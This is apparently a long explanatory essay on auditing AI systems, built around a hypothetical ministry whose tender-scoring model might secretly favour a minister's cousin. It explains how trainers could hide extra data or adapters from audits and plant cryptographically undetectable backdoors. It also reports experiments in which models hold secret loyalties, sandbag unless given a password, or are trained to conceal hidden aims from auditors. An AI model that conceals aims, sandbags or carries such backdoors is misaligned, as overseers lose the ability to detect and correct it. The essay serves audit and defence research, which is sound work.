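Undeclared examples are harder to find, since the auditor can't test for memorisation of texts it has never seen. In one segment of training, Choi and colleagues secretly added either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more in computer code. The weights moved unusually far in that segment, and repeating it with only the declared data gave a different result. But a trainer that adds undeclared examples can keep the movement normal by leaving out some declared ones or by temporarily using a lower learning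 rate than it declared. The protocol also misses modest amounts of extra data in a few segments and very small edits to the weights. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore can't detect backdoors, which are what the road builder fears most.

The protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning. It requires the trainer to hash the data before training begins, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of the data during training.

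Another weakness is that the trainer chooses its own number. This lets developers run several experiments on one dataset, but it also lets the ministry train twenty models, all with valid records, and keep the one whose errors happen to favour the cousin. A public draw, like the one for the random numbers used in scoring, would limit the ministry to a single number.

### Replaying the whole run

An auditor who gets exactly the same weights as the trainer doesn't need a tolerance for rounding differences. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to control these differences between machines so that an auditor can repeat the training and compare hashes. "Optimistic" means that outsiders accept the trainer's result unless an auditor objects.

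If the final hashes differ, the two sides compare their hashes from halfway through the run. If those match, the first disputed step is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. They keep halving the range until they find the first step on which they disagree, which takes at most 15 comparisons for 18,000 steps. A court's expert can then settle the dispute by repeating only that step.

The auditor still has to repeat all the training, which almost no one could do for the leading companies' base models. Choi and colleagues point out that a government auditor who re-ran all training would need as much computing power as every developer combined. Fine-tuning takes far less. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on about 52,000 examples in roughly four and a half hours on one Nvidia H100. An audit office could repeat a job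 of that size in full, so the ministry's own stage of training doesn't have to depend on spot checks.

Work on spot checks has continued nonetheless. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientists to verify each other's models. The scientist posts a complete plan in a tamper-evident public record before training, then commits to the run's checkpoints after each pass through the data. The verifier repeats segments of the run that are drawn at random. Because the draw comes after the commitment, a forger can't steer the verifier towards the honest segments the way Fang and colleagues did.

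The system also compares statistics of the submitted run with those of the verifier's own run. This comparison can reveal that the trainer sabotaged the updates. However, forged runs that copied genuine statistics looked no more unusual than honest ones, so only repeating the training exposed them.

Random checks on segments have the same limits as random checks on decisions. If a tenth of the segments are invented, 29 random checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one. But if the ministry confined its rigged examples to one segment out of a thousand, the verifier would have to repeat 950 segments to have the same chance of catching it.

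Nguyen and colleagues tested models with only 100,000 to 500,000 weights. The complete check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as one retraining, mainly because the verifier had to train its own model for comparison. Repeating the chosen training segments took less than 1.5 seconds. A verifier who could exactly reproduce the training of a single small model would do better to repeat all of it.

### Proofs without the training data

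All these methods require an auditor to handle the training data or the weights. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle avoid that by proving that each training step was done correctly, as the proofs described earlier do for a single decision. But training is a much larger calculation than a single decision, because each step also computes the gradient and updates the weights, and a run has thousands of steps.

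*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists what earlier systems achieved. The first practical one handled logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with about a thousand weights. Kaizen, from 2024, took 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving a thousand steps of fine-tuning would take ten days, and the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 experiment would take six months, without allowing for GPT-2's greater size. Chantasantitam and colleagues also cite a zero-knowledge proof for fine-tuning language models, but consider the amount of computation such methods need a serious obstacle to practical use.

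Liang and colleagues' system is called a proof of training, but it certifies how well the finished model performs on texts that an auditor chooses. The auditor first fixes the measure and the range of acceptable results. The trainer then commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the trainer can't adapt the model to them. The trainer proves the result without revealing the weights. Because the proof covers one evaluation, the computation it requires doesn't depend on how long the training lasted.

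For texts of 512 tokens, they report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights of the smaller models took another 138 to 206 seconds, but a trainer has to do this only once per model. Checking a proof took less than half a second. These figures are sums of separate timings for the main operations, run on made-up numbers of the right dimensions, so the time to prove a complete run of a real model may differ. The researchers also had the GPU to themselves for these timings. When others shared it, the work sometimes took up to 70 times as long.

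This would let an auditor look for favouritism without seeing the weights, as would the verifiable testing that Peng and colleagues describe. The auditor could also test whether the model had memorised a particular document, such as an unpublished version of the specification, because an unusually low loss on a text suggests the model trained on it. But the auditor would already need to have the document, and a fine-tuned model may not have memorised everything in its training data. Liang and colleagues warn against treating a certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

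In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) address the provenance of training data. Their example is a hospital that wants answers only from a model trained on its own approved records. An authority signs a description of the dataset, and a zero-knowledge proof ties the model's answers to that dataset and to commitments to the weights. The proof does not cover the training steps. They report generating proofs in under a second.

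The national audit office could act as the authority by approving and signing a set of scored tenders. The road builder could then check, without seeing any firm's prices, that the ministry's model was tied to that set. Namazi and colleagues describe a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data. This doesn't exclude other data, though, so the guarantee could also hold for a model that trained on the approved tenders and then on fifty rigged ones.

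### Training inside a protected machine

With hardware attestation, the processor signs a report on the training during training itself. Chantasantitam and colleagues run the training program inside a protected virtual machine connected to a protected GPU. The program hashes the starting weights, dataset, settings and finished weights, and the processor signs these hashes together with its measurement of the program. If the hash of the finished weights matches the one in the gazette, the report links the ministry's model to a particular dataset.

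Large datasets complicate this because they don't fit in protected memory. The program fetches examples from an ordinary disk in random order, and the machine's operator could change one after the program had measured it. The program therefore hashes each example as it uses it. An ordinary chain of hashes would depend on the order of the examples, so the program turns each hash into a large number and multiplies the numbers together, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. The result is the same in any order. Each example also carries its position in the dataset, so the operator can't substitute a different example for the one requested.

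This added little time. Training a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights took 425 minutes instead of 401 when the data stayed on disk, and the difference was negligible when the data fitted in memory. For fine-tuning models with about 4 to 8 billion weights, the extra time was at most 2.3%. The comparison was with a machine already running in protected mode, so these figures exclude the slowdown from the protection itself.

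A ministry could also chain these reports. One report would show that a certain program prepared the data, another that fine-tuning on that data produced the weights, and a third that those weights gave the road builder its 71. The researchers left training across many machines for future work, so their method doesn't cover the largest base models.

They also left out physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues showed that someone with physical access to a server can extract its signing key cheaply. A ministry with such a key could sign a report on a training run that never took place, without having to invent the checkpoints.

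Training is easier to protect from this than scoring, because the ministry scores tenders all year but fine-tunes its model only occasionally. It could do the fine-tuning in one afternoon on a machine at a neutral site, with observers from the audit office and the bidders present. Choi and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement to protect confidentiality, using a cluster that both sides trust and that is cut off from outside networks. The observers would still have to check that the machine was genuine and that the files loaded onto it were the declared ones.

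### Which claim each method supports

The methods differ in what they establish, even when they all work as intended:

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Saved checkpoints (Jia and colleagues) | Someone did the computing that produced these weights | The true data, if the trainer forged the log |
| Data order and memorisation (Choi and colleagues) | The model trained on the declared data, in the declared order | A few extra examples, small edits to the weights, reinforcement learning |
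| Exact replay (Srivastava and colleagues) | The declared inputs produce exactly these weights | Bias in those inputs |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step (Kaizen) | The same, without revealing the data | Bias in those inputs; the method is also too slow for large models |
| Proof of a result (Liang and colleagues) | These weights achieve a stated result on the auditor's texts | How the trainer produced them, and how they behave on other texts |
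| Proof of origin (Namazi and colleagues) | The model was exposed to an approved dataset | Other data |
| Attested training (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | A known program turned these inputs into these weights | Bias in those inputs, and reports signed with a stolen key |

The evidence is weakest for training with reward signals. The protocol of Choi and colleagues excludes it, and Chantasantitam and colleagues tested ordinary training, fine-tuning and compression. In principle, the ministry could commit to the practice tenders, the grader's weights and instructions, and the random seed, and an auditor could replay the whole process, including the model's practice answers. The grader would then need its own training record, because a grader that gives higher scores to answers favoring the cousin's firm will train the model to favor that firm too.

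Even if the ministry proves which documents and examples it used, the road builder still doesn't know whether the model learned the specification from them. A training set can include the full specification alongside thousands of scored tenders that contradict it, and the model may follow the tenders.

### Who reads the data

A proof that hides the training data can also hide rigged examples, so someone independent has to examine the data. If the ministry proves that it trained on the dataset with a certain hash, but nobody outside has read that dataset, the road builder has learned almost nothing about bias.

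Some of the data will have to stay confidential, for the same reasons as the tenders and the weights. Choi and colleagues suggest that the trainer might give the auditor only hashes and supply the full data and weights only on the trusted cluster. The audit office could also read the ministry's examples under a duty of confidence and publish a signed statement about their hash. Chantasantitam and colleagues offer a partial alternative, in which an attested program computes statistics about a hidden dataset. The program could report, for example, the average score given to each firm in the examples. This might expose crude favouritism, but not a rule that depended on a phrase.

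An auditor could feasibly read fine-tuning data. At one minute each, 52,000 examples would take about 870 hours, or roughly five months' work for one person. The data behind a base model is too large for anyone to read. The Pile, a public collection of training text that is small by the standards of the leading companies, takes up more than 800 gigabytes, so an auditor would have to use software to search it for planted examples.

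### Proving that nothing else happened

The hardest claim to prove is that no further training took place. The hash is enough to rule out training after the recorded run, because even one more step would change the weights. If the hash at the end of the run matches the one in the gazette, nobody has altered the file since.

The strength of the evidence recorded during a training run depends on how exactly the auditor can repeat the run. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) deals with the related problem of proving that a model has forgotten some of its data. It equates reproducing the steps in a training log with showing that the log is plausible. The auditor compares two sets of weights using a single distance, and many different sets may lie within the permitted distance. The ministry could therefore train on a few undeclared examples and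 stay within the tolerance allowed for honest rounding errors.

Exact replay removes this problem. If an auditor reruns the training from the declared starting weights, data and seed and gets bit-for-bit the same final weights, whatever else the ministry ran on its machines doesn't matter, because it didn't affect the result. Attested training offers the same assurance as long as the signing key is safe. Either way, the ministry has to prove only what went into the training, which is much easier than proving that nothing else did.

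That still covers only the file whose hash the auditor checked. Fine-tuning often produces an adapter, a small set of extra weights that software adds to the model when it runs. This leaves the base file's hash unchanged, so the ministry could commit to the base model and then load an adapter that favours the cousin. The commitment has to include every adapter, and attestation or a proof for each decision has to show that the program loaded no others. A record of one model's training also can't show that the ministry didn't train a second model elsewhere. To rule that out, the road builder needs evidence about its own score.

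The ministry usually can't document how the starting weights were trained either. It could reduce the risk that they already contain a hidden preference by choosing a widely used open model whose hash many people recorded before the ministry began planning its system. A foreign company is unlikely to have trained its model years in advance to help one minister's cousin. This argument is weaker if the government can pressure the company that made the base model, and weaker still if the hidden preference is broad, such as favouring firms from the company's own country. Auditors would then have to find the preference in the finished weights or in the model's behaviour.

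## What theory says cannot be read off a verified model

Suppose every check so far succeeds. The hardware report is genuine, a proof ties the road builder's 71 to the weights in the gazette, and an auditor has replayed the fine-tuning and got the same file. The program still might not do what people meant it to do, which Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) treat as a separate question in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. Theorists have given several reasons why verification can't settle that question, some of them weaker than they sound.

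### One rule, several readings

The specification gives up to 15 points for a firm's delivery record but doesn't cover firms without one. A model could follow the text and still give a firm founded last year no points because it has proved nothing, 15 because it has never been late, or the average of the other bidders' scores. If the road builder's rival is such a firm, this choice could change its score by up to 15 points, while only three points separate the two firms.

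The specifications that AI companies publish have similar gaps. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had language models write over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other, such as doing a task as asked and doing what is best for the business. They gave the requests to twelve leading models, and in more than 70,000 cases, most of the models' responses diverged substantially.

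Five OpenAI models follow the same document, OpenAI's Model Spec, so comparing them is more useful than comparing models from different companies. Three models judged the five models' answers against the spec. When the five gave similar answers, most of the judges found fault with all five in 0.7% of cases. When the five disagreed most, the figure was 9.7%. In some of these cases, the spec's rules conflict. Under one rule, the model should assume that users mean well, and under others it should avoid giving dangerous help, so a researcher's question about a risky subject can force it to break one of them. The requests were designed to provoke conflict, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

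The judges also disagreed with each other, mostly because they read the rules differently. Any two of them gave the same verdict 68% to 77% of the time. One approved a home-school science plan that left out evolution, since everything in the plan was true, and another failed it for the omission. Reading a rule literally can also produce the wrong verdict. In Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues' *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, the judges failed models that explained how to perform CPR, because OpenAI's rule on emergencies allowed only generic advice and a disclaimer.

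Training a model on a rule doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, even when the rule is clear. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test of 596 prompts, mostly simple everyday requests. GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec on 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking (which was also the grader) on 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the test doesn't weight prompts by importance. Training does seem to help. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026) reports that newer Claude models, trained on Anthropic's constitution, were much less likely than older ones to break the 205 rules that researchers had drawn from it.

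Such scores depend on the grader. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, regraded stored answers with two more judges. The ranking of the models stayed the same, but a single model's score varied by up to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor could therefore use a test like this to check whether the ministry's new model complies better than the old one. But if the ministry announces 90% compliance, the figure may be that high because it chose a lenient judge.

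Someone has to fill the gaps in the specification before the model can learn from it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that the people who rate training examples, along with the training algorithm, end up determining how conflicts between principles are resolved. In the tender office, the experts who scored the practice tenders decided how to treat new firms, perhaps without noticing. Their decision is in the training data but not in the published specification.

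*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows two of the law's remedies for unclear statutes. It gives models fixed rules of interpretation, and it rewrites ambiguous rules until models apply them more consistently. Early results were promising. The ministry could try the rewriting cheaply before a competition opens by having several models score a few hundred invented tenders and clarifying the specification wherever their scores differ. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) acknowledges that clear rules make violations easier to identify, which matters more for a tender office than for a general assistant.

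### Rice's theorem and a finite machine

A more radical argument is that nobody could verify compliance even if the rule were perfectly clear. Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

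The tender office example shows why. For any program P, we can write a scoring program that runs P for *n* steps on a tender of *n* pages and gives the cousin's firm six extra points if P has finished by then. This scoring program favours the cousin on some tender if and only if P eventually finishes. A procedure that could check every scoring program for favouritism could therefore also be used to determine whether each program P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

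*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem to AI models and recommends building systems that are guaranteed to stop. That guarantee isn't enough by itself. The scoring program above always stops, but the checker still fails on it because a tender can be any length. If the ministry limited tenders to 500 pages, an auditor could run P for 500 steps and see whether it finished.

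If a language model with fixed weights can read at most 16,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, it has about 10^80,000 possible full-length inputs. An auditor could in principle try them all, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply, but no computer could ever finish. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that nobody can verify a truly general AI, but accepts that the question is decidable for one fixed, finite system, though intractable in the worst case. The paper's broader claims concern systems that rewrite themselves, where a check on one version doesn't cover the next. A ministry can avoid that problem by freezing the weights and checking every replacement.

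Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program. The prover may find a shortcut that avoids trying every input, but needs an exact statement of what to prove. "Changing the owner's name never changes the score" is exact enough, but nobody knows how to express "The score reflects the quality of the bid" in mathematics. The ministry's obstacles are therefore the amount of computing required and the lack of a formal definition of fairness.

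### Locks hidden in a model

Cryptography provides a stronger argument because it also applies to finite models. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by making tiny changes to the application, such as changing the last digits of the amount requested. It could sell this service to applicants. The researchers ask whether the bank could ever detect the backdoor.

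The answer depends on what the bank can see. In the black-box case, the bank can only send the model inputs and read its answers. The company adds a small signature checker to the model and publishes nothing about it. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's answer. Without the private signing key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model answers differently from the original.

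This works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, as long as one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes they exist. In a road tender, the signature could go in the cents of the prices. A common type of signature has 512 bits, which would fit in 78 prices. An auditor could test a million invented tenders and never trigger the override. An auditor who had the weights might see the checker, though, because the construction isn't designed to hide it.

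In the white-box case, the auditor sees every weight and all the training data. Here the researchers' results cover much simpler models. One is a network with a single hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features. It describes an input as a list of numbers *x* and computes

answer = sign of Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*))

The *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* are random numbers that stay fixed, and training sets only the *wᵢ*. A dishonest trainer draws the *gᵢ* so that they look random but contain a faint pattern in one secret direction. Adding a secret key to *x* then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign, so the sum changes sign and the answer flips.

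To tell these numbers from honestly generated random ones, an auditor would have to solve certain lattice problems, which also underlie much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for one-layer networks of ReLUs, units that replace negative values with zero. It instead assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard.

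In the Fourier construction, the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof that every training step was correct would therefore pass, and so would an exact replay from the ministry's own random numbers. This is another reason to take the training seed from a public draw. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the randomness, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate it jointly.

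### How far the backdoor results reach

Later researchers have tried to extend the white-box result to larger models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) relies on obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that readers learn little from its code. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa write in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that this method is far too slow to be practical and that even the honest models have to contain scrambled code. An auditor could reasonably ask why a ministry had scrambled its model.

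Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random table that compresses the input. The backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. The trainer gets a secret change that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output. Again, only the random numbers in the first layer differ from honest training. They also report that someone without the key to the Fourier backdoor can efficiently find input changes that work at least as well as the keyholder's. A bidder could then manipulate the model without the minister's help.

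| Construction | Models covered | What the auditor may see | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any classifier | Answers only | One-way functions exist |
| Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer of cosines | All weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard |
| ReLU network (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer of ReLUs | All weights and training data | Sparse PCA is hard |
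| Compressing first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and limits on the others | All weights | None for hiding the backdoor; standard cryptographic ones for keeping others from exploiting it |

None of the white-box results in the table covers an ordinary language model, in which training changes nearly all the randomly initialized weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) comes closer to modern networks, but its claim of undetectability is a conjecture. It amplifies directions that a network has already learned for telling categories apart, and argues that every trained network contains some that an attacker could exploit. If so, verified seeds wouldn't be enough to rule out a backdoor, because an attacker would only have to search an honestly trained model for such a direction. If a ministry kept its weights secret, only the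 ministry could do that search.

Auditors have a better chance against backdoors that come from rigged examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, such as the scores attached to practice tenders. The model has to learn the secret rule from those labels, so an auditor with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.

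Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the auditor's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the text, but neither did better than chance when the secret was a problem as hard as those used in cryptography.

This makes verified training more valuable. If the seed is public, the replay is exact and the starting model is clean, the ministry can plant a backdoor only by rigging the training examples, and Kaneko's result gives the auditor a chance of catching that. The auditor still needs to know which tenders trigger the backdoor and which don't. The rigged examples are in the verified dataset, but they aren't marked, and the ministry will have chosen a trigger phrase that looks innocent.

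### What the model did, would do, and aims at

The road builder might ask what the model did with its tender, what it would do with other tenders, and whether it is trying to help the cousin. The earlier methods answer the first question well. A valid proof establishes that these weights produced the 71, and no theorem about backdoors undermines that conclusion.

A model's dispositions include what it would do with tenders nobody has submitted. Tests give some evidence of these dispositions, strongest for tenders similar to those tested. Testing a thousand ordinary tenders gives little evidence of how the model would treat one with a signature in the cents of its price. Chan adds that evaluators may find it harder to elicit the behaviour they are looking for as models become more aware of their situation. Training records also help, since fifty practice tenders with inflated scores would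 be a reason to expect inflated scores later. For a few exact properties, a mathematical proof could cover every possible input.

Internal aims are harder to define. Suppose two models both gave extra points to the cousin's firm in every test, one because it has learned to reward a phrase the firm always uses, and the other because it works out who would profit from each contract and favours the cousin. If the ministry deletes the phrase from all tenders, the first model becomes fair, but the second might recognise the firm from its directors' names and still favour it. Auditors could test for an aim by blocking one route to the favoured result and checking whether the model finds another. They could also look in the model's internal calculations for signs that it is tracking who benefits. Researchers have tried this on models in which they had planted hidden aims.

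Talk of a model's aims is useful to an auditor if it improves predictions of what the model will do, and the auditor can drop it if it doesn't. A sceptic would reply that the word "aim" adds nothing here, because the difference between the two models is one of dispositions, or what they would do once the phrase is gone. For a tender office this seems right, as far as it goes. If two models gave the same score to every possible tender, it would make no difference to any bidder if one of them somehow meant to help the cousin. But nobody can list a model's responses to 10^80,000 inputs, so an auditor has to predict most of them from a small sample. The auditor would predict different responses from a model that is tracking the cousin's profit than from one that is rewarding a phrase, and can test which predictions hold.

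In a court case, the minister's intentions might matter more than the model's goals. An order to inflate fifty scores in the training data would be evidence of the minister's intentions regardless of how those scores affected the model.

### Proving less, or letting the system do less

The ministry could reply that it never promised to prove its AI fair in every respect. It could prove a few narrow properties instead, or give the system so little power that a hidden bias would hardly matter.

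Goldwasser and colleagues offer a narrow guarantee that doesn't depend on trusting the model or its maker. The software makes several copies of an input, adds small random changes to the numbers in each, and averages the model's answers. Two inputs that differ by much less than the added noise then get nearly the same answer. A signature hidden in the cents would lose its effect if the noise changed each price by a few euros. But more noise also makes scores for ordinary inputs less accurate, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan a larger trigger. The method also wouldn't remove a trigger phrase, because it only changes numbers.

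Limiting the AI's role gives a simpler guarantee. Ordinary software could award the 75 points for price and delivery record from figures that bidders enter in a form, leaving only the 25 points for quality to the AI. The AI could then shift the gap between two bidders by at most 25 points, so a firm that led by 26 on price and delivery would win regardless of what was hidden in the weights. If the ministry reduced the AI's share to 5 points, a lead of 6 would be enough. The ordinary software could be short enough for an outsider to read, and a programmer could prove, for example, that lowering a price never lowers the score.

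The road builder lost by three points, so the AI's share could still decide its contest under either limit. The ministry could have a panel of people decide contests this close, but that would bring back some of the discretion that automation removed, along with the risk of bribes.

Gumbau Mezquita regards containment measures like these as sacrifices, since each gives up some generality, speed or certainty. A tender office can easily give up generality, because its AI only has to score tenders. The bigger problem is that the ministry presumably wanted a language model to judge quality, and nobody can define quality exactly enough to prove anything about that judgement.

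The choice of properties also matters, because a ministry left to choose will prove the convenient ones. Many rules don't concern the model's answers at all. Rhodes and Singer collected 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including company specifications, laws and financial regulations. By majority vote, a panel of three AI models classified only 489 of them as obligations an AI system could keep or break in a single response or action. The share was 68% for the companies' specifications but only 25% for rules on the conduct of financial firms, which mostly bind the firm. Procurement law probably resembles those rules, since duties such as advertising a contract or giving losing bidders time to appeal fall on the ministry.

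## Experiments on whether hidden aims can be found

The results on undetectable backdoors concern the most skilled cheating possible. An audit office would also want to know how often its staff would miss ordinary cheating. Researchers measure this by training a hidden aim into a model and having auditors look for it, usually without telling them what it is.

### A loyalty to one politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) test the case closest to the road builder's worry. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open Chinese model, to be secretly loyal to one unnamed politician. The models had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. When a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in ways that would help the politician, the trained models encouraged the user, even towards violence. They were meant to behave like ordinary assistants with everyone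 else.

Each model showed the loyalty in about 70% of the 200 test conversations that met this condition. It did so in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where the user had no extreme plans, and in at most 1% of conversations where an extremist supported a different politician. On everyday requests, the models' word choice hardly differed from the originals', so a general quality test would have shown nothing unusual.

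The researchers then audited the models with five prepared techniques. They asked the model about its loyalty, wrote the first words of its answer for it, or wrote the first words of a supposedly private scratchpad. They also gave it raw text to continue outside any conversation, and let it write the user's messages as well as its own. In addition they used Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic, in which one AI model holds long conversations with another to draw out bad behaviour. They repeated all this at five levels of knowledge:

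| What the auditor knew | Prepared techniques | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Hard to tell from the original models |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Hard to tell from the original models |
| What sets this loyalty off | 0% | Hard to tell from the original models |
| Which politician it favours | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique | Hard to tell from the original models |
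| Both | 18% in one check | Loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits |

Each percentage in the first four rows comes from only 30 answers per model and technique, so a technique that worked 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance of finding nothing. But each model gave 450 answers across the three lowest levels, and none revealed the loyalty. Knowing what triggered the loyalty didn't help the auditors, but knowing who the politician was helped a little.

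Even in the last row, a suspicious answer was weak evidence of a loyalty. The smallest original model, which had no loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of Petri's audits because it went along with an auditor playing an extremist. For comparison, the researchers repeated the audit with four other politicians' names. The prepared techniques seemed to find loyalty to those politicians in 4% to 8% of answers, compared with 18% for the real loyalty.

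An auditor could in principle find an unknown beneficiary by running such comparisons for every plausible politician and condition, but Lamerton and Roger think this would take too much computing for even a moderately long list. The problem is easier for a tender office, because its possible beneficiaries are in the register of companies and its model outputs a score. Suppose 2,000 firms bid for the ministry's contracts. An auditor could put each firm's name on the same 100 tenders and check whether any firm's average score stood out. At three dollars per million tokens, the 200,000 runs would cost about $10,000. This would expose a model that always favoured the cousin's firm, but not one that favoured it only when the tender contained a certain phrase.

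The experiment covers only one kind of loyalty, a narrow one. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* sorts loyalties by how many situations trigger them and how freely the model chooses how to respond. IAPS judged that models at the time lacked the intelligence and situational awareness to scheme for somebody across many situations, but thought they might soon acquire both. The models in the experiment also showed their loyalty less reliably outside the kind of conversation they were trained on. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with more resources could correct that.

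### What more access adds

Auditors did better in a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The model they examined sought high scores from the system that graded its answers, and its trainers had taught it to hide this aim. Three of four teams found the aim, and they succeeded because they had access to the model's internals and training data. Direct questioning never worked, according to Lamerton and Roger.

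One model and four teams provide little evidence for a general rule. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

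| What the investigator could do besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Push the model's internal values towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Read summaries of Petri's audits | 30.9% |
| Write the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Have the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Have the model continue raw text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second AI model supplied a wide variety of prompts. Without those prompts, the investigator did no better with these methods than with plain chat, partly because it often didn't use them.

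Tools that read or changed the model's internal values helped less than Marks and colleagues' game would suggest. On the models that were easiest to audit, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models trained most thoroughly against confession, the tools lowered it. The investigator was partly responsible. When it pushed a model towards honesty, the model often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. Experienced people might get better results from the same tools.

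The three best methods don't read the weights, but the auditor has to control the exact text that reaches the model, including the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. A public website doesn't allow this, so the ministry would have to grant that access or hand over the weights.

One of the hidden behaviours resembles favouritism in a tender office. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Chatting with the model rarely uncovered this, and none of the tools for examining its internal values helped. But when the investigator had the model write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the models. An auditor could likewise have the ministry's model write tenders and see whether one firm or odd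 phrase kept appearing. This test would be easy to run but not reliable, since a similar technique found nothing in Lamerton and Roger's models until the auditors knew which politician was involved.

A ministry that planted a bias would presumably also train the model to hide it. On the models that best resisted investigation, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Even that rate overstates the investigator's success by a court's standard, because the investigator had ten guesses and a court would want an auditor to commit to one.

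Wrong accusations are also a serious problem. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether auditors could spot sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during tests. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the question contained a password, and the other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

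The auditors spent 160 hours on the five models, with access to their internal activations, and classified one correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly judged all three honest ones to be sandbagging. A detector trained to recognise deception from the activations responded to one sandbagging model, but it also responded to double negatives.

The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored a sandbagging model's full performance, as long as the question came from the test on which the model was underperforming. The auditors still made only two correct classifications out of five, because the training sometimes improved honest models as well. Such training would probably not help much against a trigger phrase either, since the auditor would need correctly scored tenders that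 contained the phrase.

### A signal in ordinary answers

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) suggests that a hidden aim may leave traces in answers that look harmless. Amram instructed an assistant to secretly wish the user harm but act helpfully and honestly, because no opportunity for harm had come up. The assistant then answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do about a lazy member of a study group. Amram threw out every answer that seemed at all hostile, and the rest read like normal advice.

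A base model, which nobody has yet trained to act as an assistant, simply predicts how a text continues. Amram showed it each answer twice, once under a heading that described an assistant with a secret wish to harm the user and once under a neutral heading, and computed

evidence = log P(answer | hostile heading) − log P(answer | neutral heading)

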